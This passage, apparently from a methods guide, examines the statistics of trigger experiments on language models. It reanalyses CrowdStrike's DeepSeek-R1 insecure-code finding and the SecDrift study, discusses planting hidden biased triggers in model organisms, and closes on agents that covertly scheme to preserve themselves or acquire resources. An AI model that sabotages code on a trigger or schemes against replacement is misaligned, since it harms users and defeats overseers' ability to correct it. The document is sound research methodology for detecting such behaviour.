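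CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests that training R1 to comply may have taught it to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with negative characteristics. The insecure code would then be an example of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow behavior makes a model behave worse in unrelated areas. The experiment did not test this explanation.

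In *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, published by the law and national security outlet Lawfare, Uren (2025) suspected CrowdStrike of cherry-picking. He asked why it gave a rate for such a specific scenario but none for Taiwan, Hong Kong or other customers in Tibet, and assumed those rates were less striking.

CrowdStrike doesn't say how it chose the 121 configurations it tested. It lists 25 contexts and 9 political options, counting "none" in each list, which allows 225 combinations. One simple rule gives exactly 121. Thirteen of the contexts are particular organizations, such as CrowdStrike itself, and it would make little sense to describe these as "run by the Islamic State". If CrowdStrike used each of them only once, without a political phrase, and combined the other 12 contexts with all 9 political options, it had 13 + 12 × 9 = 121 configurations. So it may not have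 been selective about which prompts it tested, but it did select which results to publish.

### One comparison out of 120

CrowdStrike gives no p-value for the Tibet prompt, so these calculations are the author's own. Each configuration has 50 × 5 = 250 responses. The Tibet rate is exactly 68 out of 250, and the baseline must be 47 or 48 out of 250. The difference has a standard error of about 3.8 points and a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 16 points, and an unpaired test gives a p-value of about 0.03. If CrowdStrike had tested only this prompt, the result would be moderate evidence of an effect.

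But any of the other 119 prompts could have supplied the headline instead. All 120 comparisons belong to one family of tests, and the family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive among them. If the tests were independent and no phrase had any effect, using the 0.05 threshold for each would give a family-wise error rate of

1 − 0.95¹²⁰ ≈ 99.8%.

The Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.05/120, or about 0.0004. The probability of at least one false positive can't exceed the sum of the tests' separate false-positive probabilities, so it stays at or below 5% even if the tests are related. The Tibet result is far from meeting this threshold. With a baseline of 19%, a prompt would need a rate of about 33% to pass.

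Holm's method also controls the family-wise error rate, but it can detect more effects than Bonferroni. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, where m is the number of tests. If it passes, the analyst compares the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on until one fails. Suppose four triggers have p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.30. Bonferroni uses a threshold of 0.0125 for all four, so only the first passes. Holm's thresholds are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so the first three pass.

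Holm's method never finds fewer effects than Bonferroni, so there's little reason to use Bonferroni when all the p-values are available. But switching to Holm is unlikely to make the Tibet prompt's result significant, because its p-value of 0.03 could pass only if the other 119 comparisons had all passed first.

Both methods are strict because they limit the chance of even one false positive. An experimenter who wants a list of candidates for further testing might control the false discovery rate instead, which limits the expected share of false positives on the list.

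### Why the highest rate is usually too high

CrowdStrike's summary says that sensitive topics raise the likelihood of severe vulnerabilities by "up to 50%". The Tibet prompt was therefore probably the worst of the politically sensitive prompts, and selection inflates its rate just as it inflated the largest gap in the earlier search over 200 words. Suppose every phrase has a true rate of 19% and 250 runs. The more phrases an experimenter tests, the higher the top rate will be:

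| Phrases tested | Expected highest rate | Chance that at least one reaches 27.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 23% | 1% |
| 120 | 25 to 26% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 27% | 63% |

If no phrase affected the rate of insecure code, the highest of 120 rates would still typically be near 25%, and at least one would reach 27.2% about one time in ten.

The same thing happens whenever people rank noisy scores. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it inflates the top scores on 14 language-model leaderboards by between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, a test with 500 software tasks, two models shared the lead at 79.2%, of which about 0.9 points was probably luck. The record on that test rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

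Xu and colleagues corrected the scores by repeatedly drawing smaller random samples of tasks and measuring how much higher each sample's top model scored on that sample than on the full test. They checked the correction by ranking models on half of the tasks and scoring them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the top score from 2.38 to 0.73 points.

Splitting the tasks would also work for triggers. CrowdStrike could have used 25 tasks to find the worst phrase and the other 25 to measure its effect. The estimate from the second 25 would be noisier than one from all 50, but choosing the worst phrase would not inflate it. Shrinkage is an alternative that uses all the data for both purposes.

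### A shared baseline

All 120 comparisons use the same 250 baseline runs, so an error in the baseline affects every one of them. The baseline rate has a standard error of about 2.5 points. If it came out 5 points too low by chance, which is unlikely, about 30 of the 120 phrases would look significantly harmful at the 0.05 threshold even if none had any effect. Several significant results are therefore weaker evidence than they would be if each phrase had its own baseline.

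The one-in-ten chance in the table above assumes a true rate of exactly 19%. If the true rate were 21%, less than one standard error higher, the chance that at least one of 120 harmless phrases would reach 27.2% would be about three in four.

The remedy is to run the baseline more often than any single trigger. Let the baseline have n₀ runs and each of k triggers have n runs. If the behavior is about equally variable in all conditions, the variance of each estimated effect is proportional to

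1/n₀ + 1/n,

and the total number of runs is n₀ + k × n. One more run for every trigger requires k more runs in total, while one more baseline run requires only one. The best allocation makes the last run equally useful in either place, which means that

1/n₀² = 1/(k × n²), so n₀ = √k × n.

With 120 triggers, the baseline should have about 11 times as many runs as each trigger. CrowdStrike's 30,250 runs would be split into about 2,530 for the baseline and 231 for each trigger. With rates near 19%, the standard error of each effect would fall from 3.5 percentage points to 2.7. With equal allocation, CrowdStrike would have needed about 70% more runs to match that precision. Adding 50 baseline runs per task to the existing design would have reduced the standard error to 2.6 points with only 8% more runs in total.

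### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test on the largest effect accounts for both the search and the shared baseline. If no phrase matters, the 605 responses to each task are interchangeable, and their configuration labels carry no information. The analyst proceeds as follows:

1. Randomly shuffle the 121 labels among the responses to each task, keeping five responses per label.
2. Recalculate all 120 trigger effects and record the largest.
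3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Count how often the largest shuffled effect is at least as large as the largest real one. That share is the p-value, already corrected for the search.

This can be more powerful than Bonferroni because the shuffles preserve the relationships between the tests. Its null hypothesis is that none of the phrases matters, so a small p-value is most clearly evidence that at least one does. The responses also have to be interchangeable, and they might not be if CrowdStrike had run all the Tibet prompts on one day and the baseline on another.

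Only CrowdStrike can run this test, since it hasn't published the individual responses. A rough version that treats all the responses as independent gives a p-value of about 0.3 for a largest gap of 8.2 points. The p-value is higher than the earlier figure of one in ten because this version includes the noise in the baseline.

These calculations may understate the strength of CrowdStrike's evidence because they ignore differences between tasks. As with Zhou and colleagues' programming problems, treating the runs as independent can overstate the noise in a claim about the tested tasks alone. If the true rates of CrowdStrike's 50 tasks had a standard deviation of about 33 percentage points, the p-value for the Tibet prompt on those tasks would fall to about 0.0004, right at the Bonferroni threshold. Shuffling within each task automatically accounts for these differences.

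### What the Tibet prompt can't settle

The headline figure is therefore weak evidence that political words affect R1's code. It isn't evidence against an effect either, because even if the Tibet prompt truly raised the rate of insecure code by 8.2 points, an experiment of this size would pass the Bonferroni threshold only about 9% of the time.

Pooling all the prompts that mention Tibet would give a far stronger test. If CrowdStrike built its configurations as suggested above, Tibet appears in 12 of them, with 3,000 responses. The natural baseline is the same 12 contexts without a political phrase, which also have 3,000 responses. The difference between the two groups would have a standard error of about 1 point instead of 3.8, so even a 4-point effect would pass the correction for 120 tests. Pooling would also leave only eight tests to correct for, one for each political phrase. CrowdStrike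 has the data for this comparison but hasn't published the pooled rates.

Readers can easily mistake one configuration's rate for a pooled result. For example, Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It*, describes 27.2% as the rate when a request mentioned Tibet, without saying that the request also involved industrial control systems.

That omission matters because the headline comparison changes two things at once. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* quotes an earlier Washington Post article on CrowdStrike's research, which reported flaws in 22.8% of programs for industrial control systems when the request named no group or region. Neither report confirms that these figures come from the same runs. If they do, mentioning the control system accounts for 3.8 of the 8.2 points, and adding "based in Tibet" accounts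 for the other 4.4, with a p-value of about 0.26.

The article also gives a much higher rate, 42.1%, for control systems run by the Islamic State. R1 refused 61% of the requests for that group, so this rate probably covers about 100 answers. The difference from the 19% baseline would then have a p-value of about 0.00001, or 0.001 after the Bonferroni correction. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain all of the results. But the Islamic State is an enemy of many governments, and the same article says that Western models won't help it either, so this result only weakly supports a theory about topics that are sensitive in China.

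### Requests the model refused

R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always wrote it. CrowdStrike read R1's reasoning and found that the model often planned a full answer, sometimes with code, before declining in a single sentence. According to the article Slashdot quotes, the Islamic State was the only other group or region for which R1 flatly refused requests.

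This difference is much too large to be chance. At least 23 of the 50 tasks must have had refusals, even if the refusals were concentrated on as few tasks as possible. If the baseline had no refusals, a sign test that counts each task once gives a p-value of about 0.0000002, which remains highly significant after correction for 120 comparisons. The refusals are the study's clearest evidence that a political phrase changes R1's behavior.

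They also make it difficult to interpret the vulnerability rate among the remaining answers. Suppose half of the tasks produce vulnerable code 2% of the time and the other half 36% of the time, for an average of 19%. Now suppose that mentioning Falun Gong has no effect on the quality of the code, but R1 refuses 70% of requests for the safer tasks and 20% for the riskier ones. It refuses 45% overall, and the vulnerability rate among its answers rises to

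(0.30 × 2% + 0.80 × 36%) / (0.30 + 0.80) ≈ 27%.

If R1 instead refused the riskier tasks more often, the rate would fall to about 11%. So the phrase could appear to make the code worse or better without affecting it, and more runs would not fix this.

CrowdStrike doesn't say how it treated refusals, but it probably left at least some of them out of the 42.1% rate. If the rate covered all 250 responses, it would be a multiple of 0.4 percentage points, and 42.1 isn't.

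Comparing rates within each task and then averaging them removes the distortion in the example above. It can't remove all bias, because R1 might refuse in just those runs where it would have written unusually good or bad code. Counting each refusal as secure code doesn't solve this, because it measures how often a request leads to vulnerable code, and a model that refused everything would look perfectly safe.

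Kashif, Sadek and colleagues found both problems in tests for bias in *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026). Three small models answered questions about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions. Two never refused. The third, Llama 3.1, refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. The usual procedure discards refusals before scoring, which hides this difference. But when Kashif and colleagues kept the refusals, most of the scoring tools that could detect bias scored the refusals as unbiased, which made the model seem fairer to North Koreans. In a second set of prompts, the filter looked for "I can't" with a straight apostrophe and missed 20 refusals with a curly one, all for North Koreans, so the measured difference in refusals depended on punctuation.

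They recommend reporting each group's refusal rate and its score among answered requests. Trigger experiments need both numbers for each phrase, measured on the same tasks.

In a later study of insecure code, *What's in America's Code?* (2026), the American consulting firm Booz Allen tested four Chinese models and one American model with 27 trigger conditions. Because of refusals, it could score only 1,016 of 3,389 runs for vulnerabilities, an average of fewer than eight per model and trigger, before any division by task. Booz Allen reports that one Chinese model produced 130% more vulnerabilities when it was told that it was working for the US government. The report gives no confidence interval for this figure, which could depend heavily on which tasks the model refused.

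### When the judge makes mistakes

CrowdStrike's rates also depend on the language model that judged the code. The judge's sensitivity is the share of vulnerable programs it flags, and its specificity is the share of secure programs it passes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how errors of both kinds distort a measured rate. For vulnerable code, the formula is

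measured rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

If sensitivity and specificity are the same with and without the trigger, subtracting the two measured rates gives

measured effect = true effect × (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The factor in brackets is less than 1 for any imperfect judge, so a judge with constant error rates makes a real effect look smaller.

CrowdStrike's judge was 91% accurate on 85 ratings, which means it made eight mistakes. CrowdStrike also reports an F1 score of 0.89, which combines false alarms and missed vulnerabilities into one number. If this score refers to vulnerable code, the human rater must have found about 32 to 40 vulnerable responses. Depending on how many of the eight mistakes were false alarms, R1's true baseline rate could be between 5% and 24%, even ignoring the sampling error in such a small check. But the corrected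 gap between the Tibet prompt and the baseline would be about 10 points in every case, so constant judge error affects the measured trigger effect much less than it affects the rates themselves.

The greater danger is that the judge makes different mistakes when the trigger is present. Suppose its eight mistakes were evenly divided between false alarms and missed vulnerabilities, so that it normally flags about 8% of secure programs. If it flagged 18% of secure programs for a customer in Tibet, this alone would produce the 8.2-point gap. CrowdStrike doesn't say whether the judge's input included the system prompt. Even if it didn't, R1 may have mentioned Tibet in its code or explanation. The 85 ratings can't rule out such a difference in error rates, because they amount to less than one response per configuration.

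Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real comparison of two models in which a judge's error rates differed between them. On biology answers, the judge's sensitivity + specificity − 1 was 0.38 for one model but only 0.09 for the other. Correcting both scores as if the judge were equally reliable for each could reverse which model appeared better, with a confidence interval that excluded the true value.

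Evidence is mixed on how much irrelevant details affect LLM judges. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) cites work in which adding redundant code changed judges' verdicts without changing what the program did, but *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found that completely irrelevant context barely changed most judges' accuracy in safety evaluations. An experimenter can test a judge by giving it identical programs labeled with different customers. Blind human ratings of equal numbers of responses with and without the trigger would also help.

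Attacking the finished program tests its security without anyone having to judge the code. In the experiment that Luria describes, the AI company Hirundo asked Qwen3-Coder, a Chinese coding model, to build an app for storing secrets, changed only the customer, and attacked each app with ready-made exploits. It tested 190 apps for each named customer. *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West* (Uren, 2026) reports that 70% of the apps for a US defense contractor failed, compared with 59% for a Chinese one.

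An unpaired test of that difference gives a p-value of about 0.02. This supports CrowdStrike's broader suspicion about Chinese models, but all the apps came from a single task, so the result is weak evidence about other code. Hirundo also sells a method for removing such biases, so it has an interest in finding them.

### Choices made after seeing the results

Corrections for multiple testing cover only the comparisons an analyst counts. Hirundo tested four kinds of customer, including the neutral prompts, and measured insecurity by whether any attack succeeded and by whether users could read each other's secrets. Four customers form six pairs, so the two measures gave 12 possible comparisons before Hirundo repeated part of the experiment with a security instruction. Its three headline gaps don't all use the same measure or the same comparison group. Unless Hirundo chose the comparison of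 US and Chinese contractors in advance, the Bonferroni threshold for 12 comparisons would be about 0.004, and a p-value of 0.02 would not pass.

CrowdStrike had similar choices. It could have counted a program as vulnerable at a score of 3, 4 or 5, and it doesn't say which cutoff it used. It could also have included or excluded refusals, and compared the Tibet prompt with the plain baseline or with prompts about control systems elsewhere. These options alone allow 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 analyses of the same responses. There's no evidence that CrowdStrike tried several and picked the most striking one, but even a single analysis can mislead if the data influenced the choice of analysis.

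Labeling with a language model adds further choices, because the labels depend on the prompt and the settings. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) had 18 models label texts for 37 social science tasks and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. By choosing among the models and a few paraphrased prompts, a researcher could have produced a significant result for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect and hidden 98.1% of the real effects. The experiments used texts rather than code, but an LLM that judges whether code is secure is also assigning labels.

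The usual remedy is preregistration, which means publishing a dated plan before collecting the data. For the Tibet question, the plan might name one main test, comparing all prompts that mention Tibet with the same contexts with no place named. It would also fix the tasks, the number of runs, the judge's prompt, the cutoff for vulnerable code and the treatment of refusals. Researchers could still run other comparisons, but they would report them as exploratory and correct for how many they ran.

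*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) points out that this remedy has a weakness, because researchers can query a released model at any time and could find a result before registering the plan. The paper proposes registering the complete procedure and then running it on the first suitable model that a company releases afterwards.

To test this, they used two tasks with no real effect and 11 ways of prompting models from four companies. They counted a false effect of 3 percentage points or more as a successful hack. In about 73% of cases, a setup that produced a false effect on one model did not do so on the next. When they then followed their own procedure, six of the seven setups that had worked on the previous model failed on the new one.

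This would suit a claim about language models or Chinese coding models in general, but not one about R1 itself, because a new model might lack the bias even if R1 really has it. R1's weights are public and fixed, so other researchers can write new coding tasks, register the Tibet comparison and run it on the same model that CrowdStrike tested.

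## Industry words and insecure code in the SecDrift study

An experiment that finds no trigger effect needs as much checking as one that finds an effect, because an insensitive design can miss a real effect. *SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, July 2026) tested whether mentioning a hospital, a power grid or a nuclear plant changes how secure a model's code is, and reported no significant effect. Its controls are unusually thorough, but its main tests could have missed fairly large effects, and some of its other analyses did find a difference.

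### The experiment

The study uses nine Python tasks, each chosen for one type of vulnerability. Seven models answered a plain baseline version of every task five times, giving 315 responses. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran then wrote two further versions of each task for each of eight sectors, including energy, finance, healthcare and nuclear power. These two conditions have 2,520 responses each, which brings the total to 5,355 including the baseline. An automatic filter kept words such as "urgent" out of the prompts, so time pressure can't explain any effect.

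Two scanners, Bandit and Semgrep, searched the programs for insecure patterns without running them. A program counted as vulnerable if either scanner flagged it. One model, GPT-OSS 120B, returned only empty responses, so the results cover six:

| Prompt | Flagged programs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 33 of 235 | 14.0% |
| Sector terminology only | 259 of 1,958 | 13.2% |
| Full industry prompt | 223 of 1,959 | 11.4% |

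The gap between the baseline and the full industry prompts was 2.7 points, with a p-value of 0.24. No single sector differed significantly from the baseline, even before correction for the eight comparisons.

### Matched prompts

A matched prompt differs from the baseline only in the feature under test, which in the terminology condition is the vocabulary. Software replaced general words with sector words from a fixed list. In the nuclear version, for example, "database" became "component DB" and "users" became "operators". Everything else stayed the same, including the function's signature (the inputs it must accept) and a worked example of how to call it, so a change in the task can't have caused or hidden an effect. The rate fell by only 0.8 points (p = 0.76).

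The full industry prompts also describe the system the developer is working on and what the function is for. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran checked these prompts and found that all nine tasks had lost the explicit signature and the worked example. Six had different inputs, and three asked for a different operation. One, for example, changed from retrieving data to submitting a transaction.

In factorial terms, the sector context and the looser specification are aliases because they always appear together. The study acknowledges this and argues that it can't have produced a false positive, since the result was null, but it could have produced a false negative. If the context made code 3 points less secure and the looser specification made it 6 points more secure, the code would be 3 points more secure overall, which is close to what the study found. The only clean comparison tests vocabulary,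 so the study has no test of the context alone.

The remedy is to keep the whole baseline prompt and add the context to it. Andročec (2026) did this in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*. Two coding agents each created 100 web applications from a fixed specification, then created them again from the same text plus one paragraph of security requirements. The added paragraph reduced scanner findings per application by 35% (95% interval: 29% to 40%).

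Keeping the core text identical doesn't completely isolate the effect of the wording. The agents treated the requirements as features to build, and the applications listed roughly twice as many outside software packages. The extra paragraph also made the prompt longer. Andročec suggests adding a paragraph of equal length with no security content as a placebo trigger.

### Placebo sectors

A placebo trigger is an added phrase of similar length and form that shouldn't change the behavior. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran used two placebo sectors, e-commerce and online education, which the US government doesn't class as critical infrastructure. They wrote these prompts the same way as the critical-infrastructure prompts and at about the same length, leaving out the signature and example in both.

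The placebo rate was 10.5%, close to the 11.4% for the real sectors (p = 0.63). The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −2 to +4 points. If the seriousness of critical infrastructure had made the models more careful, the placebo rate should have stayed near the baseline. Critical infrastructure itself therefore has at most a small effect on the flag rate, and something all the industry prompts shared probably lowered it. The placebo can't show whether that was the context or the looser specification.

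Placebos would be just as useful for interpreting a positive result. CrowdStrike's unpublished rates for ordinary customers, such as "a healthcare provider", would show how much DeepSeek-R1's code changes when the prompt names any customer at all.

### Two tasks account for the gap

The scanners flagged programs on only three of the nine tasks:

| Type of vulnerability | Baseline | Industry prompts | Difference |
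|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure deserialization (loading stored data in a way that can run hidden code) | 100% | 88.3% | −11.7 points |
| Path traversal (letting users reach files outside the intended folder) | 16.0% | 1.4% | −14.6 points |
| Command injection (letting users' input run as a system command) | 16.0% | 19.5% | +3.5 points |
| Six other types | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

Without the first two tasks, the baseline rate is 2.2% and the industry rate is 2.5%. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran therefore call the gap a "composition artifact". That term usually means that two groups contain different mixes of tasks, but here the mixes were almost identical. The exclusion shows that the drop is confined to two tasks. It's a weak test of whether the drop is real, because any average effect disappears when the analyst removes the tasks that produce it.

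Their other analyses suggest that the effect is real, at least for these tasks. In a mixed-effects regression, the full industry prompts reduced the odds of a flag by 62%, but neither terminology alone nor any particular sector had a significant effect. They also ran a permutation test like the one described earlier. The p-value was 0.044 when they shuffled the condition labels within each task and 0.24 when they shuffled them across all tasks.

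The two p-values differ because most of the variation is between tasks. The scanners flagged every baseline program on one task and none on six others. The main test treats this variation as noise, although every task appears in every condition. Comparing each task with itself removes it. The average of the nine task differences is

(−11.7 − 14.6 + 3.5 + 6 × 0) / 9 ≈ −2.5 points.

Counting only run-to-run noise, the standard error of the average difference is about 1.2 points, so the 95% interval runs from about −5 to 0. The industry prompts probably lowered the flag rate slightly on these nine tasks. Estimating the effect on coding tasks in general means treating the nine task differences as a sample, and a t-test on them gives an interval from about −7 to +2.

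Sector wording may not have caused the drops, because both of the affected tasks had also changed in the industry version. The path traversal prompt fixed the folder in advance instead of accepting it as an input, and the deserialization prompt asked for several file formats instead of one.

### What the scanners couldn't see

A measure has a floor effect when it is at its minimum and can't show a change. Six tasks had a flag rate of 0% in every condition, either because the models wrote secure code or because the scanners missed the flaws. To find out which, Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran each reviewed the same 90 programs from these tasks, 15 per task. They agreed on 75 and settled the rest by discussion.

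They judged 24 of the programs vulnerable, none of which the scanners had detected. These included 14 of the 15 programs for displaying a user profile, which could let an attacker's script run in a visitor's browser, and 7 of the 15 for storing passwords.

A scanner that passes every program has a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1, so the earlier formula for judge error multiplies the true effect by 0, and even a very large trigger effect would go undetected. The deserialization task has the opposite problem, a ceiling, because its baseline rate was already 100% and no trigger could raise it.

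The human review found flaws in 8 of 29 baseline programs, 10 of 29 with sector terminology and 6 of 32 with full industry prompts. These counts show no sign of a hidden increase, but the 95% interval for the change from baseline to full industry prompts runs from about −30 to +12 percentage points.

Other work has found that programs that pass these scanners can still be vulnerable. In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) had AI agents attack Python programs that had passed Bandit and Semgrep. The attacks fully or partly succeeded on 95 of the 654 programs (about one in seven). Those programs came from collections of security-sensitive or deliberately vulnerable code, so the share in ordinary code could be quite different.

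### How large an effect the study could have missed

For the overall comparison, the usual formula gives a standard error of

√(0.140 × 0.860 / 235 + 0.114 × 0.886 / 1,959) ≈ 0.024, or 2.4 points.

The 95% interval for the effect of the industry prompts therefore runs from about −7 to +2 points. The data are compatible with a drop of half the baseline rate, but not with an overall rise of much more than 2 points. About 90% of the variance in the estimate comes from the small shared baseline, so adding more industry responses would hardly have narrowed the interval.

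The results for single sectors are much less certain. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran describe them as "a substantive null, not merely low power", because the study had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 9 points. That is correct for a fall, from 14% to about 5%. A rise is harder to detect because rates closer to 50% are noisier, and the same calculation gives about 13 points. With the Bonferroni correction for eight sectors, the chances of detecting a rise in one sector are roughly:

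| True rate in the sector | Rise | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 19% | 5 points | 10% |
| 22% | 8 points | 32% |
| 24% | 10 points | 52% |
| 27% | 13 points | 79% |

The study would therefore detect an 8-point rise, about the size CrowdStrike reported for its Tibet prompt, only about one time in three. These figures apply to tests that ignore which task each program came from, as the sector tests did. Comparing programs within each task would have given a better chance of detecting a rise on these nine tasks.

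### Testing for equivalence

A high p-value isn't evidence that two conditions are the same. An equivalence test can provide evidence that any difference between them is too small to matter. The experimenter first chooses a margin, the smallest effect that would matter in practice, and then tries to reject the null hypothesis that the true effect is at least that large.

The standard method uses two one-sided tests. One checks whether the data rule out effects above the positive margin, and the other checks whether they rule out effects below the negative margin. If both p-values are below 0.05, the experimenter can conclude that the effect is too small to matter. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains that this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margins. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each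 test allows a 5% error at its own end.

An effect can pass this test and still differ significantly from zero, in which case it is real but negligible. If it passes neither test, the experiment is inconclusive. With a margin of 5 points, the SecDrift results look like this:

| Compared with the baseline | 90% interval | Within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|
| Sector terminology only | −4.7 to +3.1 | Yes |
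| Full industry prompts, all sectors | −6.6 to +1.3 | No |
| Full industry prompts, nuclear sector | −5.7 to +4.6 | No |

The nuclear sector had the rate closest to the baseline, and even it would not pass. Neither would any of the other seven.

The equivalence test result for terminology is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 5-point margin is more than a third of the baseline rate and the study didn't choose it in advance. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls margins taken from the data "exclusion bounds". They show which effects the data rule out, but they don't establish equivalence, since an analyst can always find some margin that passes.

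A margin needs a practical justification. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a margin of 5 points to compare its eight best-performing models because the gap between them and the next group was 30 to 48 points. For SecDrift, a natural comparison is the difference between models. Among the five models that answered every prompt, flag rates ranged from 11.6% to 16.1%, a difference of 4.5 points. Any effect of wording within a 3-point margin would therefore be smaller than the effect of switching from the worst of these models to the best.

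The margin also determines the size of the experiment. To have an 80% chance of passing at 3 points when the true effect is zero, the standard error must be about

3 / (1.645 + 1.28) ≈ 1.03 points,

which takes about 2,300 programs in each condition. SecDrift came close to that for its industry prompts, but its baseline had only a tenth as many.

Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, recommend doing this calculation before the experiment. They reanalyzed a comparison of two training methods in which each model had been trained only twice. With so few runs, the equivalence test would have passed only about 3% of the time. An 80% chance of passing would have required 12 runs per method, even if the methods were exactly equal.

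### Planting a trigger of known strength

Power calculations assume that the measurements work. A positive control tests this assumption by including a condition in which the effect is known to exist. In a trigger experiment, researchers can train a copy of the model to misbehave when a certain word appears, measure how strongly it responds, and then run the full experiment on it. If the experiment misses a planted effect of 8 points, its failure to find natural triggers of that size is little evidence that there are none.

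Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, describe a way to build such models. They planted three biases in Llama 3.1 8B, one of which made the model choose a lower dose when the patient was Asian. For each bias, they made two sets of medical questions that differed only in whether the triggering feature was present. They trained the model to give the biased answer with the trigger and the original answer without it. They then measured the trigger effect by comparing how often the model gave the biased answer on each set.

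They could also adjust the strength by averaging the weights of the trained and original models:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights.

The planted bias has its full strength at q = 1 and disappears at q = 0, but its strength doesn't change in proportion to q. For one model with an age bias, the rate of biased answers stayed between 72% and 76% as q fell from 1 to 0.8, and dropped below the researchers' threshold only when q was 0.6 or lower. Wang and colleagues used this method to keep the altered models realistic. An experimenter could also use it to create a weak trigger, provided they measure the effect at each setting.

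For SecDrift, this might mean training a copy of one of its models to write insecure code slightly more often when the prompt mentions a power grid. Repeating the full experiment many times on that copy would show how often the design detects the trigger. If the planted flaw let attackers run scripts in a visitor's browser, the scanners would probably miss it every time, and no power formula would have predicted that failure.

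Planted behaviors can also show how often an investigation fails. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviors and had an AI agent investigate each one. The agent identified the behavior in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat alone and in 58% with the best additional tool. If that agent found nothing in a new model, that would be weak evidence that the model had no hidden behavior. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the behavior into the model, so passing a positive control is mainly evidence that a method can detect triggers similar to the planted one.

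Controls that take less work can catch some of the same problems, such as giving the scanners programs with known flaws or adding an instruction that should clearly change the code. The security paragraph in Andročec's experiment shows that scanners can detect a change in prompt wording when its effect is large.

### Why SecDrift doesn't refute the DeepSeek finding

SecDrift tested no politically sensitive words, so its null result is not evidence against CrowdStrike's claim about them. Its prompts mention dispatchers, patients and grid operators, but not Tibet, the Uyghurs or Falun Gong. A model's code could easily change in response to those political names but not to the name of an industry. CrowdStrike also used a language-model judge, which may detect flaws that SecDrift's tools, Bandit and Semgrep, can't.

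SecDrift tested DeepSeek-R1, but the model returned code for only 327 of its 765 prompts (43%). The scanners flagged six of those programs. In the baseline, R1 produced ten programs from 45 prompts. All the baseline programs for the three tasks where the scanners ever flagged anything came from the other five models, so none were R1's. R1's baseline rate of 0% therefore doesn't measure how secure its code normally is, and the study can't show whether industry words changed that.

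Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran attribute the empty responses to the model itself, because the provider reported no errors. Another possible cause is the study's limit of 2,048 tokens per response. R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, the two models with empty responses, both reason before they answer and may have reached the limit before writing any code. A new test of the political words should give R1 enough tokens to finish, keep the task text identical in every condition, and include placebo places with no political significance in China.

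## Triggers of rare behavior in agents that may scheme

An AI agent schemes when it covertly pursues a goal that its user did not set. For example, an agent updating a company's software might quietly make itself harder to replace. In the SecDrift baseline, the scanners flagged 14% of programs. Scheming is usually much rarer than that when nothing in the prompt encourages it, so an experiment with a few hundred runs may contain no cases. The usual standard errors are then useless, and researchers are tempted to look only at situations where they have already seen an agent scheme.

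### Near-zero rates and one missing tool

In *Understanding when and why agents scheme* (March 2026), Hopman, Elstner and colleagues varied two groups of factors. Agent factors were the model, its system prompt and the tools it could use. Environmental factors were the stakes, the amount of oversight and how much the agent could influence the outcome. The experiments used four realistic settings that each gave the agent an opportunity to preserve itself, acquire resources or protect its goals from change.

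Without added encouragement, the agents almost never schemed. Elstner reports one exception, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which schemed in 3% of runs in one setting. Prompt snippets written to encourage agency and the pursuit of goals could produce high rates of scheming, but snippets taken from real agent products rarely did. In one case, removing a single tool lowered the rate from 59% to 7%. More oversight sometimes raised the rate, by up to 25%.

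The drop from 59% to 7% is so large that an experiment with only 20 runs in each condition would find a significant difference more than nine times in ten. The result is harder to interpret, because an agent without the tool may be less inclined to scheme or only less able to. The experiment also started from a condition in which scheming was common, so it provides little evidence about what would change a rate of 1%.

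The 3% result is much less certain. If it came from three cases in 100 runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.6% to 8.5%. If another model had no cases in 100 runs, randomly dividing the three cases between the two models would produce a split at least this uneven about 25% of the time (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.25). Gemini's rate was also selected as the highest across several models and settings, so it probably overstates the true rate.

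### What zero cases can rule out

If a behavior has probability p, the chance of seeing no cases in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with zero cases is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

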